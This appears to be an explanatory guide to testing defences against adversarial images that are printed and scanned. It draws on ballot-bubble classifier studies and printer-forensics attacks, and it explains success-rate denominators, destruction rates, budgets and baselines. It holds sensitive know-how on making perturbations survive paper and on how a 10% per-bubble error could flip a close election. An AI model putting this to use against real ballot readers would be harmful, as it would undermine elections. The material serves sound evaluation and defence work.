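# Testing defences against printed-and-scanned adversarial images: how to measure and report attack success rates

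## What must an attack survive when it is printed and scanned?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. A classifier is a trained program that assigns an image to a category, such as "cat" or "filled bubble". In most research on adversarial images, the attacker changes pixel values in a file and gives that same file to the classifier. But machines that read ballots, forms or identity papers take their input from a sheet of paper, so an attacker who wants to fool them through the paper needs an alteration that survives printing and scanning.

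The print-and-scan channel is everything that happens to an image between the digital file sent to the printer and the cropped scan given to the classifier. It changes every image, attacked or not, so testing a defence on printed and scanned images also tests the channel.

### Attacks, budgets and defences

The attacker starts with an unmodified picture, the source image x, and adds a perturbation δ. A perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, so that ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. A typical attack searches within that limit for the δ that maximises the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label.

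The small p stands for the measure of distance. Under ℓ∞, no pixel may change by more than ε, so on a grey scale from 0 to 255 a budget of 8/255 allows every pixel to move by up to eight levels. The ℓ2 measure is the Euclidean length of the change, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 is the number of pixels that differ. A budget in one measure can't be converted into a budget in another. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) uses ballot images of 2,000 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and sets budgets of ε = 16/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 20 for ℓ1. If every pixel changed by the full 16/255, the changes would add up to about 125, six times the ℓ1 budget. But an ℓ1 attack can concentrate its total of 20 on a few pixels and change those heavily.

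Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and trained parameters, and can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the classifier's outputs. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks into three kinds. In a decision-based attack, the attacker receives only the label, and in a score-based attack, the attacker also receives the class probabilities. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker uses the labels to train a substitute model and attacks it with white-box methods, hoping that the resulting images also fool the original.

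A defence is any change to the classifier, or to the steps before it, that is meant to keep its labels correct on attacked images. One example is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. Another is a filter that cleans each image before classification.

### One bubble, from file to label

On many American paper ballots, voters fill in small printed ovals called bubbles, and a tabulator scans the sheet and labels each bubble blank or marked. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six classifiers for this task, attacked them, then printed the attacked bubbles and scanned them again. Their physical attack tries to produce a bubble that looks empty to the voter but that the classifier labels as marked. No real tabulator uses these classifiers, but the study examines what could go wrong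 if vendors adopted similar ones.

Each bubble is an image of 40 by 50 pixels. At 200 dots per inch (dpi), it covers 0.2 by 0.25 inches of paper, and the researchers placed the bubbles half an inch apart on a letter-size sheet. An attack must first survive resizing. One of their classifiers, a vision transformer named Twins, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. When they attacked images at that size, shrank them to 40 by 50 for printing and enlarged them again, most of the adversarial signal disappeared. They therefore computed the perturbation on the small image and made the enlargement part of the model under attack. They also chose a printer resolution of 1200 dpi, exactly six times the scan resolution, because with a fractional ratio the software has to blend neighbouring pixels.

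A monochrome laser printer has only black toner, so it imitates grey with patterns of dots, a technique called halftoning or dithering. If each scan pixel is six printer dots wide and six high, it covers 36 dot positions. Each position is either black or bare, so the pixel can have 37 tones, and adding or removing one dot changes its tone by about 7 of the 255 grey levels. A perturbation of 4/255 is therefore smaller than the change from one dot, and one of 16/255, the largest that Mahmood and colleagues judged invisible on paper, equals about two dots. These figures are only a rough guide, because real halftone patterns run across pixel boundaries.

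Halftoning can remove an adversarial perturbation even when the image is never printed. *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes it as a purely digital defence. After halftoning, attacked images produced internal features close to those of the clean originals and stayed easy to recognise. Blurring and JPEG compression suppressed the perturbation less well. Laser printers generally use a different halftoning algorithm, so the paper's figures do not apply to them, but a test on printed images still applies a similar defence to every image, whether or not the tester intends it.

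Printed dots come out larger than intended, partly because toner spreads and partly because of optical and electrostatic effects, and this darkens the image. The enlargement, called dot gain, has a nonlinear effect, so the same two extra dots may visibly change a pale area but not a dark one. Printer behaviour also varies slightly from sheet to sheet. The best-known symptom is banding, faint horizontal stripes across the page that disturb whole rows of neighbouring pixels together.

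The ballot study used a sheet-fed Fujitsu scanner set to greyscale at 200 dpi. Each scan pixel gathers light from roughly 36 dot positions, which turns the dots back into grey and smooths away fine structure. Rollers pull the sheet over the sensor, and changes in their speed stretch or shrink the image along its length. The scanner also applies a tone curve and rounds the result to whole grey levels. A single grey level sent to the printer therefore comes back as a spread of levels. *Low-Cost Anti-Copying 2D Barcode by Exploiting Channel Noise Characteristics* (2020) models that spread for counterfeited barcodes with a generalised Gaussian distribution, a bell curve whose tails can be made heavier or lighter.

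Some scanners adjust contrast to whatever is on the page. Kamal and colleagues encountered this with sheets that held only empty bubbles. They mixed in filled bubbles and printed a black bar at the foot of each page to give the scanner a fixed reference for dark. This matters for test design because an attacked image can scan differently depending on what else is on the sheet.

Software then has to find the bubble. The 2025 pipeline undoes the stretch, lines the scan up with a reference page (registration), corrects the tones with a calibration profile, and cuts out each bubble at its known coordinates. Small alignment errors damage fine patterns most. If a perturbation alternates between +ε and −ε from one pixel to the next and the crop lands half a pixel off (about 0.06 millimetres at 200 dpi), each new pixel averages one of each, and the perturbation cancels completely. A perturbation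 that keeps the same sign over a block ten pixels wide is weakened only at the block's edges. *Digital press characterization and artifacts prediction and reduction* describes the same sensitivity in measurements of printing presses, where a slight misregistration of the scan badly distorts fine detail.

After printing and scanning, the bubbles were darker and noisier than the files the classifiers had learned from, and accuracy fell even on unattacked bubbles. The smallest of the neural networks, SimpleCNN, labelled 75.0% of unattacked printed bubbles correctly, compared with 100% of the files. Mahmood and colleagues therefore put a denoiser in front of every classifier. They trained this small network on 10,000 pairs of bubbles before and after printing, plus 10,000 unprinted bubbles that it had to return unchanged. The denoiser brought SimpleCNN back to 100% but added some blur. They built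 it to improve accuracy and used no adversarial images in its training. But it smooths each image before classification, which can remove a perturbation along with the noise, so a ballot reader described as having no defence may already contain a filter that acts as one.

### What gets through

The function T represents the whole print-and-scan process and changes slightly with each print or scan. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x, the classifier receives T(x + δ). The perturbation that remains is T(x + δ) − T(x), which may look quite different from δ.

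Research on hiding data in printed images gives the most useful account of which differences survive printing and scanning. In *‘Print and Scan’ Resilient Data Hiding in Images*, Solanki, Madhow and colleagues (2006) hid data in pictures so that a reader could recover it from a printed copy. They described each image by its Fourier coefficients, which split a picture into waves. Low frequencies carry broad shading and high frequencies carry fine detail. Most steps of laser printing and flatbed scanning damaged the high frequencies more. Halftoning is designed to put its rounding errors there, since people hardly notice noise at that scale. Weak coefficients were also damaged more than strong ones. Cropping, for example, multiplies the image by a window that equals one inside the frame and zero outside, which spreads each coefficient into its neighbours. This spreading barely changes a strong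 coefficient but swamps a weak one.

A faint, finely detailed perturbation is therefore among the least likely to survive printing, and computing an attack on a digital file does not penalise that form. Some signals do survive. Solanki and colleagues recovered several hundred bits from a printed picture without error by using strong, low-frequency coefficients. If an attack fails after printing and scanning, that particular perturbation was fragile, but a different one within the same budget might succeed.

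Resemblance to the original δ doesn't predict success very well either. Kamal and colleagues compared the perturbation in the file with the one they recovered from the scan, using three standard measures of similarity, and none of the three tracked which attacks worked. This evidence is limited, because the attack whose perturbation was best preserved on two of the measures changed only one pixel and had mostly failed even as a file. Still, an ℓ1 attack did best against three of their four classifiers after printing and scanning, whereas ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks had done best on files. One possible reason, which they do not propose, comes from the dot arithmetic. An ℓ1 attack can change a few pixels by many dots, but an ℓ∞ attack at 16/255 cannot change any pixel by more than about two.

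Some of these effects repeat exactly and others do not. Scanning a sheet a second time repeats only part of the channel.

| Step | Does it differ when the same sheet goes through the scanner again? | Does it differ when the same file goes to the printer again? |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing and page layout | No | No |
| Halftoning | No | Not at the same place on the page with the same settings |
| Toner, dot gain, banding | No | Yes |
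| Paper | No, apart from wear | Yes |
| Feed speed and position in the scanner | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor noise and rounding | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic contrast | Slightly | Yes, above all if the neighbouring images change |
| Registration and cropping | Yes, by small amounts | Yes, by small amounts |
| Denoiser and classifier | No | No |

### What the threat model has to fix

A threat model states what the attacker can do, knows and wants. It can be brief when the attack uses only digital files. Printing and scanning involve more people and machines, and a success rate means little unless the tester says who controls each of them.

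An attack must first survive printing. In the ballot study, the attacker has compromised the company that prints the ballots and controls the blank page completely, but cannot touch a ballot once a voter has marked it. The attacker can therefore make an empty bubble read as marked, but cannot make a marked one read as empty. Mahmood and colleagues used an office laser printer. They pointed out that commercial offset printing is less noisy, but kept the laser printer because towns that run out of ballots print more on ordinary machines. An attacker with a better press would face a less noisy channel than the one they measured.

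The scanner usually belongs to the defender, here the election office, which sets its resolution and can replace it. An attack tuned to one scanner may therefore have to work on another.

Even for ballots, researchers disagree about what the attacker knows about the classifier. The American voting-equipment standard, VVSG 2.0, bars manufacturers from keeping their specifications proprietary. Mahmood and colleagues and Kamal and colleagues take this to make white-box attacks realistic. Acharya and colleagues reply that nobody has yet settled what the rule means for machine-learning systems, and they assume that the attacker knows neither the weights nor the architecture. Both positions are defensible while no certified product exists, so a tester should report which one applies and, separately, what the attacker knows about the print-and-scan channel. The 2025 attack used the classifier's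 weights but ignored the denoiser. For their printed tests, Acharya and colleagues let the transfer attacker train the substitute model on printed and scanned samples, so an attacker without the weights can still know a good deal about the channel.

The tester should state how many prints each attacker may make, and whether the attacker may scan them, look at the labels and keep only the best sheet. For a black-box attacker, the tester should also state how many queries are allowed.

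Last, the attack may have to get past a person who looks at the paper. A voter who sees a smudge in an empty bubble may ask for another ballot, so the perturbation budget is meant to keep changes too faint to notice. Mahmood and colleagues judged by eye that changes up to 8/255 were invisible on screen and up to 16/255 on paper. Kamal and colleagues asked six election-security experts to look at printed examples and took the most common answer, which for ℓ∞ was also 16/255. Individual answers ran from 4/255 to 32/255, depending on the expert and the classifier under attack, so a single figure for "imperceptible" leaves out an eightfold range of opinion.

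### Many ballots or one document

All the blank bubbles on a ballot should look the same, so an attacker who finds one good perturbation can print it on thousands of sheets. Because the toner, paper and scan vary from sheet to sheet, the attack should be judged by how often that one design works over many prints. Mahmood and colleagues argue that even a 5% success rate could change the result of a close race in which many voters leave the contest blank.

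*Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* (Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues, 2025) describes a document forgery attack on a system that identifies which printer produced a scanned page. The forger alters the image, reprints it on the same printer, and tries to make the system identify a different one. The system takes a majority vote over ten patches of the page. Each document needs its own perturbation, and the attack succeeds only if that one sheet passes. An average over many prints is a poor guide to whether it will, particularly if the forger can print ten copies, test them privately and submit the best. A forger who cannot test has one chance. The ballot attacker, by contrast, can succeed even if most sheets fail, as long as the failures do not attract attention.

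### Why a photograph is a different test

Much of what researchers know about printed adversarial images comes from experiments that used cameras. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed clean and adversarial pictures, photographed the pages with a phone, and used software to crop each picture and warp it back to a square. They deliberately did not control the conditions of the photographs, so that the variation might destroy perturbations that depend on exact pixel values.

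A scanner removes most of that variation because it holds the page at a fixed distance and supplies its own light. *Printing variability of copy detection patterns* (2022), a study of fine printed patterns that help to expose counterfeits, used a flatbed scanner to rule out the effects of lighting and unsteady hands. It also found that the scanner itself did not cause differences between positions on the page, and left phones for later work.

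Scanning avoids the perspective and lighting changes that a camera introduces, but it leaves the halftone pattern and alignment errors of a fraction of a pixel, which act at the same scale as a faint perturbation. Mahmood and colleagues note that the 2016 experiment did not consider printer dithering. A perturbation built for cameras also uses part of its budget to withstand changes of angle and distance that never occur on a scanner bed. A success rate from photographs is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for scans, and evidence from cameras needs to be labelled as such wherever it appears.

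### Weak attacks without any defence

With either device, an attack can fail before any defence is applied. Purnekar and colleagues ran two standard attacks that did not account for printing. On the digital files, both attacks succeeded on every patch that the system had previously labelled correctly. After reprinting and scanning, one succeeded on 27.2% of those patches and the other on 22.8%. Part of this drop is specific to the task, because reprinting on the same printer restores the traces that the system looks for, and its developers had already trained it to handle reprinted pages.

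The ballot classifiers had no such training, and the attack success rate fell more steeply in some cases. At 16/255, VGG-16 misread every attacked blank bubble when given the digital images, but none after they were printed and scanned. VGG-16 had no defence against adversarial images. If the researchers had added one and tested it only on paper, it would have scored perfectly even if it did nothing.

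## What counts as a success, and out of how many images?

VGG-16 misclassified none of the attacked bubbles after printing, so the attack's success rate against it is zero however one counts. Most results fall between 0% and 100%, and the percentage then depends on which outcomes the tester counts as successes and which images are in the denominator. Two testers can therefore correctly calculate success rates of 51% and 60% from the same scans.

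### The three rates

Let c(z) = 1 if the classifier labels image z correctly and 0 if it does not. Let xᵢ be a source image, xᵢ′ its attacked version, and T, as before, the print-and-scan channel.

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the classifier still reads correctly. For n printed and scanned images,

robust accuracy = Σ c(T(xᵢ′)) / n.

The attack success rate needs an eligible set E, which contains the images on which a success would count. Let gᵢ = 1 if the attacker achieves the goal on image i, and 0 otherwise. Summing over E only,

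attack success rate = Σ gᵢ / |E|.

Testers often restrict E to images that the classifier labels correctly without the attack, so that errors it would make anyway don't count as attack successes.

The destruction rate is the share of digitally successful adversarial images that stop working after the physical process:

destruction rate = Σ c(xᵢ)·[1 − c(xᵢ′)]·c(T(xᵢ′)) / Σ c(xᵢ)·[1 − c(xᵢ′)].

The denominator is the number of images that the classifier labels correctly as clean files and incorrectly as attacked files. The numerator is the number of those images whose attacked version it labels correctly after printing and scanning.

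The attack success rate equals one minus the robust accuracy only if both rates cover the same images, the classifier would read all of those images correctly without the attack, and any wrong label counts as a success. Mahmood and colleagues use this conversion to turn a published robust accuracy of 70.69%, measured on small colour photographs, into a success rate of 29.31%. If the classifier had misread 7% of the clean photographs, and these stayed wrong under attack, the attack would have caused only 22.31 of the 29.31 percentage points of error. Dividing 22.31 by the 93% of images that the classifier read correctly before the attack gives a success rate of 24%.

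Denominators can also change within a single table. In the 2025 ballot study, the simplest classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), correctly classified 84.8% of unattacked blank bubbles after printing, but 98.4% of bubbles attacked with a budget of 4/255. This difference probably comes from how the bubbles were selected, not from the attack improving the classifier. The researchers attacked only bubbles that the SVM had already classified correctly, whereas the 84.8% seems to come from unfiltered bubbles. Subtracting one figure from the other would therefore give a meaningless negative effect.

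### One test, four percentages

Suppose a tester prints and scans attacked versions of 100 images. The eligible set is the 90 images whose unaltered originals the classifier labels correctly both before and after printing and scanning. The attacked files fool the classifier on 80 of these 90. After printing and scanning, 48 of those 80 still fool it, as do 3 of the 10 that failed as files. The classifier still gets the 10 ineligible images wrong.

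| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction rate | (80 − 48) / 80 | 40% |
| Success among digital successes | 48 / 80 | 60% |
| Success among eligible images | (48 + 3) / 90 | 56.7% |
| Error rate over all images | (48 + 3 + 10) / 100 | 61% |

Robust accuracy over all 100 images is 39%. Subtracting this from 100% gives the 61% error rate, which includes ten errors that the attack did not cause. Over the 90 eligible images, robust accuracy is 39/90, or 43.3%, and subtracting this from 100% gives the attack success rate, 56.7%.

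The 60% and 56.7% success rates apply to different attackers. An attacker who can run the classifier themselves will test the files first, print only the 80 that work, and succeed with 60% of them. An attacker who cannot run it will have to print all 90 and will succeed with 56.7%.

The example also depends on why the ten images were ineligible. The destruction rate formula requires only that the classifier reads the clean file correctly. If the classifier read four of the ten correctly as clean files, misread them as clean prints, and also misread the attacked files, those four would be added to the denominator, and the destruction rate would be 32/84, or 38%.

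The destruction rate leaves out the three late successes because its denominator contains only attacks that had worked as files. The 2025 ballot study recorded late successes against CaiT, a vision transformer. At a budget of 8/255, CaiT read all 500 attacked blank bubbles correctly as files but misread 13 of them (2.6%) after printing and scanning. The destruction rate is undefined in this case because no attack had worked as a file, which makes the denominator zero.

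An attack can have a low destruction rate without being dangerous. An attack that fools the classifier on 10 of 90 files, and still fools it on 9 of those after printing, has a destruction rate of 10% and a success rate of 10%. Another that fools it on all 90 files, and on 45 of them after printing, has a destruction rate of 50%, but its success rate is also 50%, five times that of the first attack.

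Published definitions allow several of these counts. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, divides the number of successful attacks by the total number of adversarial examples. But researchers disagree about what an adversarial example is. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers to include every image that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it does, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. In the example, the survey's formula gives 51/100 under his definition, and 48/80 if the term covers only files that fooled the classifier.

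Papers also differ in whether the classifier must read the original image correctly for an attack to count, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes. Many papers require this, but some count any attacked image that receives a different label from its original. Under the looser rule, a perturbation that corrects an existing error counts as a success for the attacker. The name of the measure varies too. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a simulated attack on radar images, reports a "fooling rate". A reader comparing two papers therefore needs the counts behind each percentage.

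### Where the destruction rate comes from

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the destruction rate in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, their 2016 experiment with printed pages and a phone camera. They wrote that all earlier work had assumed the attacker could feed data directly into the classifier. They attacked Inception v3, which sorts photographs into ImageNet categories, and printed clean and attacked versions of the images on the same sheets at 600 dpi.

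The adversarial images came from three attack methods. The fast method takes a single step and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The basic iterative method takes many steps of one grey level each and clips the result to stay within the budget. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability for the image. Each method ran at four budgets, from 2 to 16 grey levels.

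For every combination of method and budget, the researchers selected two sets of 102 images, the first at random. The second included only images that, as digital files, were classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked. The correct label could not be among the classifier's top five predictions for the attacked image, and the classifier's confidence in its top prediction had to be at least 0.8. The table gives the destruction rates for the top prediction, with the random set before the slash and the prefiltered set after it.

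| Budget (grey levels) | Fast | Basic iterative | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% / 5.1% | 40.4% / 60.0% | 72.2% / 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% / 14.6% | 52.1% / 64.7% | 86.3% / 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% / 32.4% | 52.4% / 77.5% | 90.3% / 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% / 49.5% | 71.7% / 80.8% | 82.1% / 93.1% |

Cruder methods had a larger share of their successes survive being photographed. The researchers suggest that iterative methods find subtler perturbations, which the camera destroys more easily. Larger perturbation budgets helped in almost every case.

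The success rate on randomly selected images estimates how often an attack works when the attacker can't choose the image, as when a forger must alter one particular document. The rate on prefiltered images estimates how often it works when the attacker can pick a promising image and check the file before printing it. A ballot printer is closer to this second case, because one good blank bubble can be reused.

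Prefiltering helped the attacker with the fast method, but with both iterative methods the prefiltered images lost more of their successes than the random ones. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that an iterative method often reaches high confidence through delicate adjustments that do not survive printing and photography. The filter may also have picked easily recognised images, which may return to their correct labels once the camera weakens the perturbation. At 16 grey levels, the classifier read 93.3% of the clean photographs correctly in the prefiltered basic iterative test, but only 72.9% in the random one. Either way, an attacker who chooses images by digital confidence may choose badly, so the prefiltered rate is not an upper limit on what a better choice could achieve.

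The random selection also shows that accuracy can stay almost the same while the results for individual images change. With the fast method at 16 grey levels, the classifier correctly identified 36.3% of the attacked files and 36.4% of their photographs. The destruction rate was 12.5%, so printing and photography stopped some attacks from working, but they also caused errors on roughly as many other images.

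The paper concludes from the same test that an attacker could expect the classifier to misread about two thirds of the images. This is the error rate over all photographs, like the 61% in the worked example. The classifier also misread 20.2% of the clean photographs, so a report that quotes the two thirds as an attack success rate should give the clean error rate too.

### What the attacker wants

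An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives one particular wrong label. Carlini and colleagues give malware detection as a case where only one direction of error may matter, because the attacker wants the detector to pass a malicious program as harmless.

When a classifier has more than two categories, a targeted attack can miss its target category and still cause an error. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018), which tests targeted attacks on a classifier of aerial scenes, therefore reports the attack success rate and the total error rate in separate columns. All its images were classified correctly before the attack, so earlier errors cannot explain the difference between the columns.

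The 2016 experiment did not separate the two. The least-likely-class method aims at a chosen label, but the destruction rate measures only whether the correct label has returned. If a photograph of an attacked dog image is labelled "cat" instead of the intended "aeroplane", the attack still counts as having survived. For an attacker who needs "aeroplane", more attacks may have failed than the table shows.

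A test can also set a stricter goal than a wrong first guess, such as keeping the correct label out of the classifier's five best guesses. With that goal, the destruction rate for the fast method at 16 grey levels rises from 12.5% to 40.0% in the random selection.

A bubble has only two possible labels, so targeted and untargeted attacks on it are the same, but the direction of the change still matters. Mahmood and colleagues call the change from blank to marked "Over" and the change from marked to blank "Under", and their attacker, the printer, can attempt only "Over". At 16/255, SimpleCNN had a digital robust accuracy of 50% on 500 blank and 500 marked bubbles, and all the errors were on blank ones. Subtracting the robust accuracy from one gives a success rate of 50%, but the "Over" attack succeeded on all 500 blank bubbles.

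This affects how to read the 2026 ballot study, in which Kamal and colleagues printed mixtures of the same kind. Their ℓ1 attack left CaiT with a robust accuracy of 50.1% on the printed images. They report that their classifiers commonly misread all the blank bubbles at some budget while reading all the marked ones correctly. If that happened here too, the success rate on blank bubbles was close to 100%. A tester can avoid this guesswork by reporting the success rate for each direction separately.

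A wrong label may not achieve what the attacker wants. If the voter left the contest blank, a misread bubble becomes a vote for the attacker's candidate. If the voter already marked that candidate, nothing changes. If the voter marked someone else, the machine reads two votes in one contest, called an overvote, and should return the ballot.

Mahmood and colleagues calculate the effect of an attack on a race with a two-point margin in which 12% of ballots leave the contest blank. They assume that every ballot carries the attack, that the classifier misreads 10% of the attacked bubbles, and that 30% of voters whose ballots are returned resubmit them unchanged, so that those ballots count for neither candidate. The vote shares in their example add up to only 93%, so the figures here use 45% and 43%, which give the same outcome. The trailing candidate gains 1.2 points from blank contests and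 reaches 44.2%, while the leader loses 3% of 45 points and falls to 43.65%. A success rate of 10% per bubble is therefore enough to change the winner. A test report should state whether it counts wrong labels, wrong votes or wrong results as successes, and give any assumptions that connect them.

### Sheets that never get a label

Some sheets never reach the classifier because the printer jams, the scanner pulls in two pages at once, or the software cannot find the alignment marks. In the 2016 experiment, each printed page had a QR code in every corner, and the researchers discarded the whole photograph if the software missed any of the four. They typically lost 3% to 6% of the images and reported a maximum loss of 10%. Since clean and attacked versions shared a sheet, each discarded photograph removed both.

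Discarding unusable images is harmless only if the losses are unrelated to the attack. A perturbation could, for example, disturb the alignment and make its own images unusable. The tester can bound the effect by counting the missing images first as failures of the attack and then as successes. For the fast method at 16 grey levels, the published percentages are consistent with 102 photographs, of which 99 were usable, and the classifier misread 63 of those 99. The error rate is 63.6% of the usable images and between 61.8% and 64.7% of all 102. If 10% of the images were missing, the two limits would be ten percentage points apart.

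How to count a lost sheet depends on whether the same thing would happen in real use. A jam in the tester's printer is unrelated to the defence, so the tester can print the file again and record the jam. The tester must set the rule for repeating a sheet before the test begins, and the rule must not depend on the label, or the tester may repeat only the inconvenient results. Replacing the lost image with a different one is worse than reprinting it, because the sample gradually fills with images that print and align well.

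Images that the defended system rejects belong in the denominator. A rejection is a failure for an attacker who wants a wrong label, but it may be a success for one who wants to delay the count or send voters back for new ballots. Suppose the system in the worked example rejected 6 of the 90 eligible sheets, all of them among the 39 that the classifier would have read correctly. The success rate for wrong labels would remain 51/90, or 56.7%. If the tester dropped the six sheets, the rate would rise to 51/84, or 60.7%, and the defence would look weaker because it had rejected them. Reporting separate counts for wrong label, correct label and no label lets readers calculate the success rate for whichever goal they have in mind.

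The ballot studies are less useful on this question. Mahmood and colleagues assume that every step up to and including cropping the bubbles works correctly. That is reasonable for a study of classifiers, but a test of a complete ballot reader would have to measure those steps.

### A budget judged on paper

An attack should count as a success only if the attacker stayed within the perturbation budget. The budget limits changes to the digital file, but the person who might notice the attack sees the printed image, where halftoning can hide a change that is visible on a screen.

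Measuring the scan cannot establish whether the attacker kept to the perturbation limit, so somebody has to look at the printed sheets. When Kamal and colleagues compared ℓ∞ perturbations before and after printing, the typical difference (root mean square error) was 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker's whole budget was 16/255, or 0.063. Printing and scanning had altered the perturbation by about as much as the attacker was allowed to alter the image.

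Six election-security experts chose an imperceptible level for each combination of six attacks and four classifiers, using examples printed at six budgets. For each attack, the researchers then took the most common answer across all experts and classifiers.

For the ℓ∞ attack, the most common answer was 16/255, given by 10 of the 24 participants, while nine gave lower answers and five gave higher ones. For the ℓ1 attack, the most common answer was 20, given by 11 participants, and the other 13 all gave lower answers. The paper calls this procedure majority voting and defends using the most common values by arguing that the averages were even larger. But the ℓ1 average was 12.25, and most ℓ1 answers were below the budget that the study then treated as invisible.

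The experts agreed far more when they looked at the same classifier. The next table shows their ℓ1 answers, along with the robust accuracy after printing at the most common budget for each classifier and at the pooled budget.

| Classifier | The six answers | Most common | Robust accuracy at that budget | Robust accuracy at the pooled budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 74.6% | 50.1% |
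| VGG-16 | 4, 8, 8, 8, 20, 20 | 8 | 94.4% | 70.8% |
| SVM | 8, 8, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 8, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 97.1% | 97.1% |

Nobody on the panel accepted a budget of 20 for CaiT. For ℓ∞ attacks on CaiT, three experts chose 4/255 and three chose 8/255, also below the study's budget of 16/255. For printed images, CaiT's robust accuracy was 97.0% at 8/255 and 54.0% at 16/255, so most of the reported loss of accuracy comes from perturbations that all six experts considered too visible. An attack exploits the weaknesses of a particular classifier, so the same budget can produce different patterns for different classifiers. Mahmood and colleagues had already noticed conspicuous artefacts in their attacks on CaiT.

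Pooling also affects which attack looks strongest. At the pooled budgets, ℓ1 was the strongest attack on VGG-16, with a robust accuracy of 70.8%, compared with 94.6% for ℓ2 and 100% for ℓ∞. At the budgets the experts most often chose for VGG-16 itself, this lead almost disappeared, with 94.4% for ℓ1, 94.6% for ℓ2 and 96.0% for ℓ∞. An attack limited to ten pixels, the limit the experts most often chose for VGG-16, was stronger than all three, with a robust accuracy of 90.1%.

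The panel's answers are approximate for other reasons too. The available ℓ1 budgets jumped from 20 to 200, so an expert who could have tolerated 50 had to answer 20. The six panelists were also unlike typical voters, because they were specialists who knew they were looking for a perturbation. A more direct test would give people ordinary-looking ballots, some of them attacked, and record how many ballots they question. The tester could then report the success rate at each budget alongside the share of people who noticed.

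Whether the typical observer is the right standard depends on the attack. A forged document may need to fool only one clerk. But thousands of voters may see an altered ballot design, and a few complaints could expose it, so the changes have to get past the most observant voters. For the ℓ∞ attack on CaiT, the strictest experts chose a budget of 4/255, at which CaiT still classified 99.9% of the printed bubbles correctly.

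## What should the attack be compared with?

Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of attacked images after they are printed and scanned. Printing and scanning alone may have caused some of those errors, and any disturbance of the same size might have caused others. If the classifier has a defence, the 10% also doesn't show how many attacks would have succeeded without it. The tester needs a baseline for each of these.

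| Baseline | What the tester classifies | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prints | Source images, printed and scanned without an attack | Errors that the print-and-scan channel causes alone |
| Digital attack | The attacked files, before printing | What the channel does to this particular attack |
| Random noise | Prints of the source images with random noise as large as the attack | Errors that noise of that size would cause |
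| Unoptimised control | Prints with a pattern that resembles the attack but that nobody optimised | Errors that come from the pattern's presence and general look |
| Undefended classifier | Prints from an equally thorough attack on the classifier without its defence | What the defence contributes |

A matched control is a printed change that is the same size as the attack but is not optimised to fool the classifier. Random noise and the unoptimised pattern are both matched controls.

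### Clean prints

Printing and scanning an image can mislead a classifier even without an adversarial perturbation. *Printing and Scanning Attack for Image Counter Forensics* (James, Gupta and Raviv, 2020) tested neural networks that detect whether someone has blurred, compressed or otherwise processed a photograph. On digital files, two leading detectors identified the type of processing with about 99% accuracy. The researchers then printed processed and unprocessed photographs on three office printers and scanned them all on one machine, without adding adversarial perturbations. Both detectors proved vulnerable to this treatment. They rely on faint traces in fine detail, which printing and scanning also alter.

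If a tester had added a perturbation to those photographs and reported only the error rate, the attack would have looked powerful even if it did nothing. James and his co-authors also found that good accuracy on prints from one printer did not imply similar accuracy on the same images printed on another. The clean prints used as a baseline therefore have to come from the same printer and scanner as the attacked prints.

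The baseline also has to come from comparable images. In the test by Mahmood and colleagues, the SVM did better on attacked prints (98.4%) than on clean ones (84.8%), probably because the two sets of images were selected differently. Other figures in the paper show how much of the gap selection can explain.

An appendix gives the SVM's accuracy on 1,000 random bubbles, half blank and half marked. The SVM classified 93.7% of the files correctly and, with the denoiser in front of it, 92.4% of the prints. If it classified all 500 marked bubbles correctly each time, it also classified 437 of the blank files (87.4%) and 424 of the blank prints (84.8%) correctly. These percentages match the two clean figures beside the attack results, so those figures almost certainly describe the random sample.

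The attacked bubbles were all ones the SVM had read correctly as files, so a fair baseline would use clean prints of bubbles selected the same way. In the random sample, 437 blank bubbles met that condition, and the SVM read at most 424 of them (97.0%) correctly on paper. Selection could therefore explain most of the gap between 84.8% and 98.4%, and the remaining 1.4 points could easily arise by chance in samples of about 500. If the SVM misread the files of some bubbles but read their prints correctly, the fair baseline would be lower than 97.0% and selection would explain less of the gap.

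The paper does not report whether clean and attacked bubbles shared sheets, so differences between print batches remain possible. Half of the clean sample consisted of filled bubbles, while the attacked set contained only blank ones. This difference may also have affected the scanner's contrast.

In the later ballot study, Kamal and colleagues obtained a similar result that selection cannot explain. VGG-16 correctly classified 97.2% of clean prints but all 1,000 prints attacked under the ℓ∞ budget. It had correctly classified the digital files of every blank and filled bubble in the validation set, so excluding misclassified files would have removed none of them. If the clean sample was about as large as the attacked one, a gap of 28 errors per 1,000 is also too large to be due to chance. The remaining possible explanations are differences between sheets, scanning sessions or processing,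 none of which the paper discusses.

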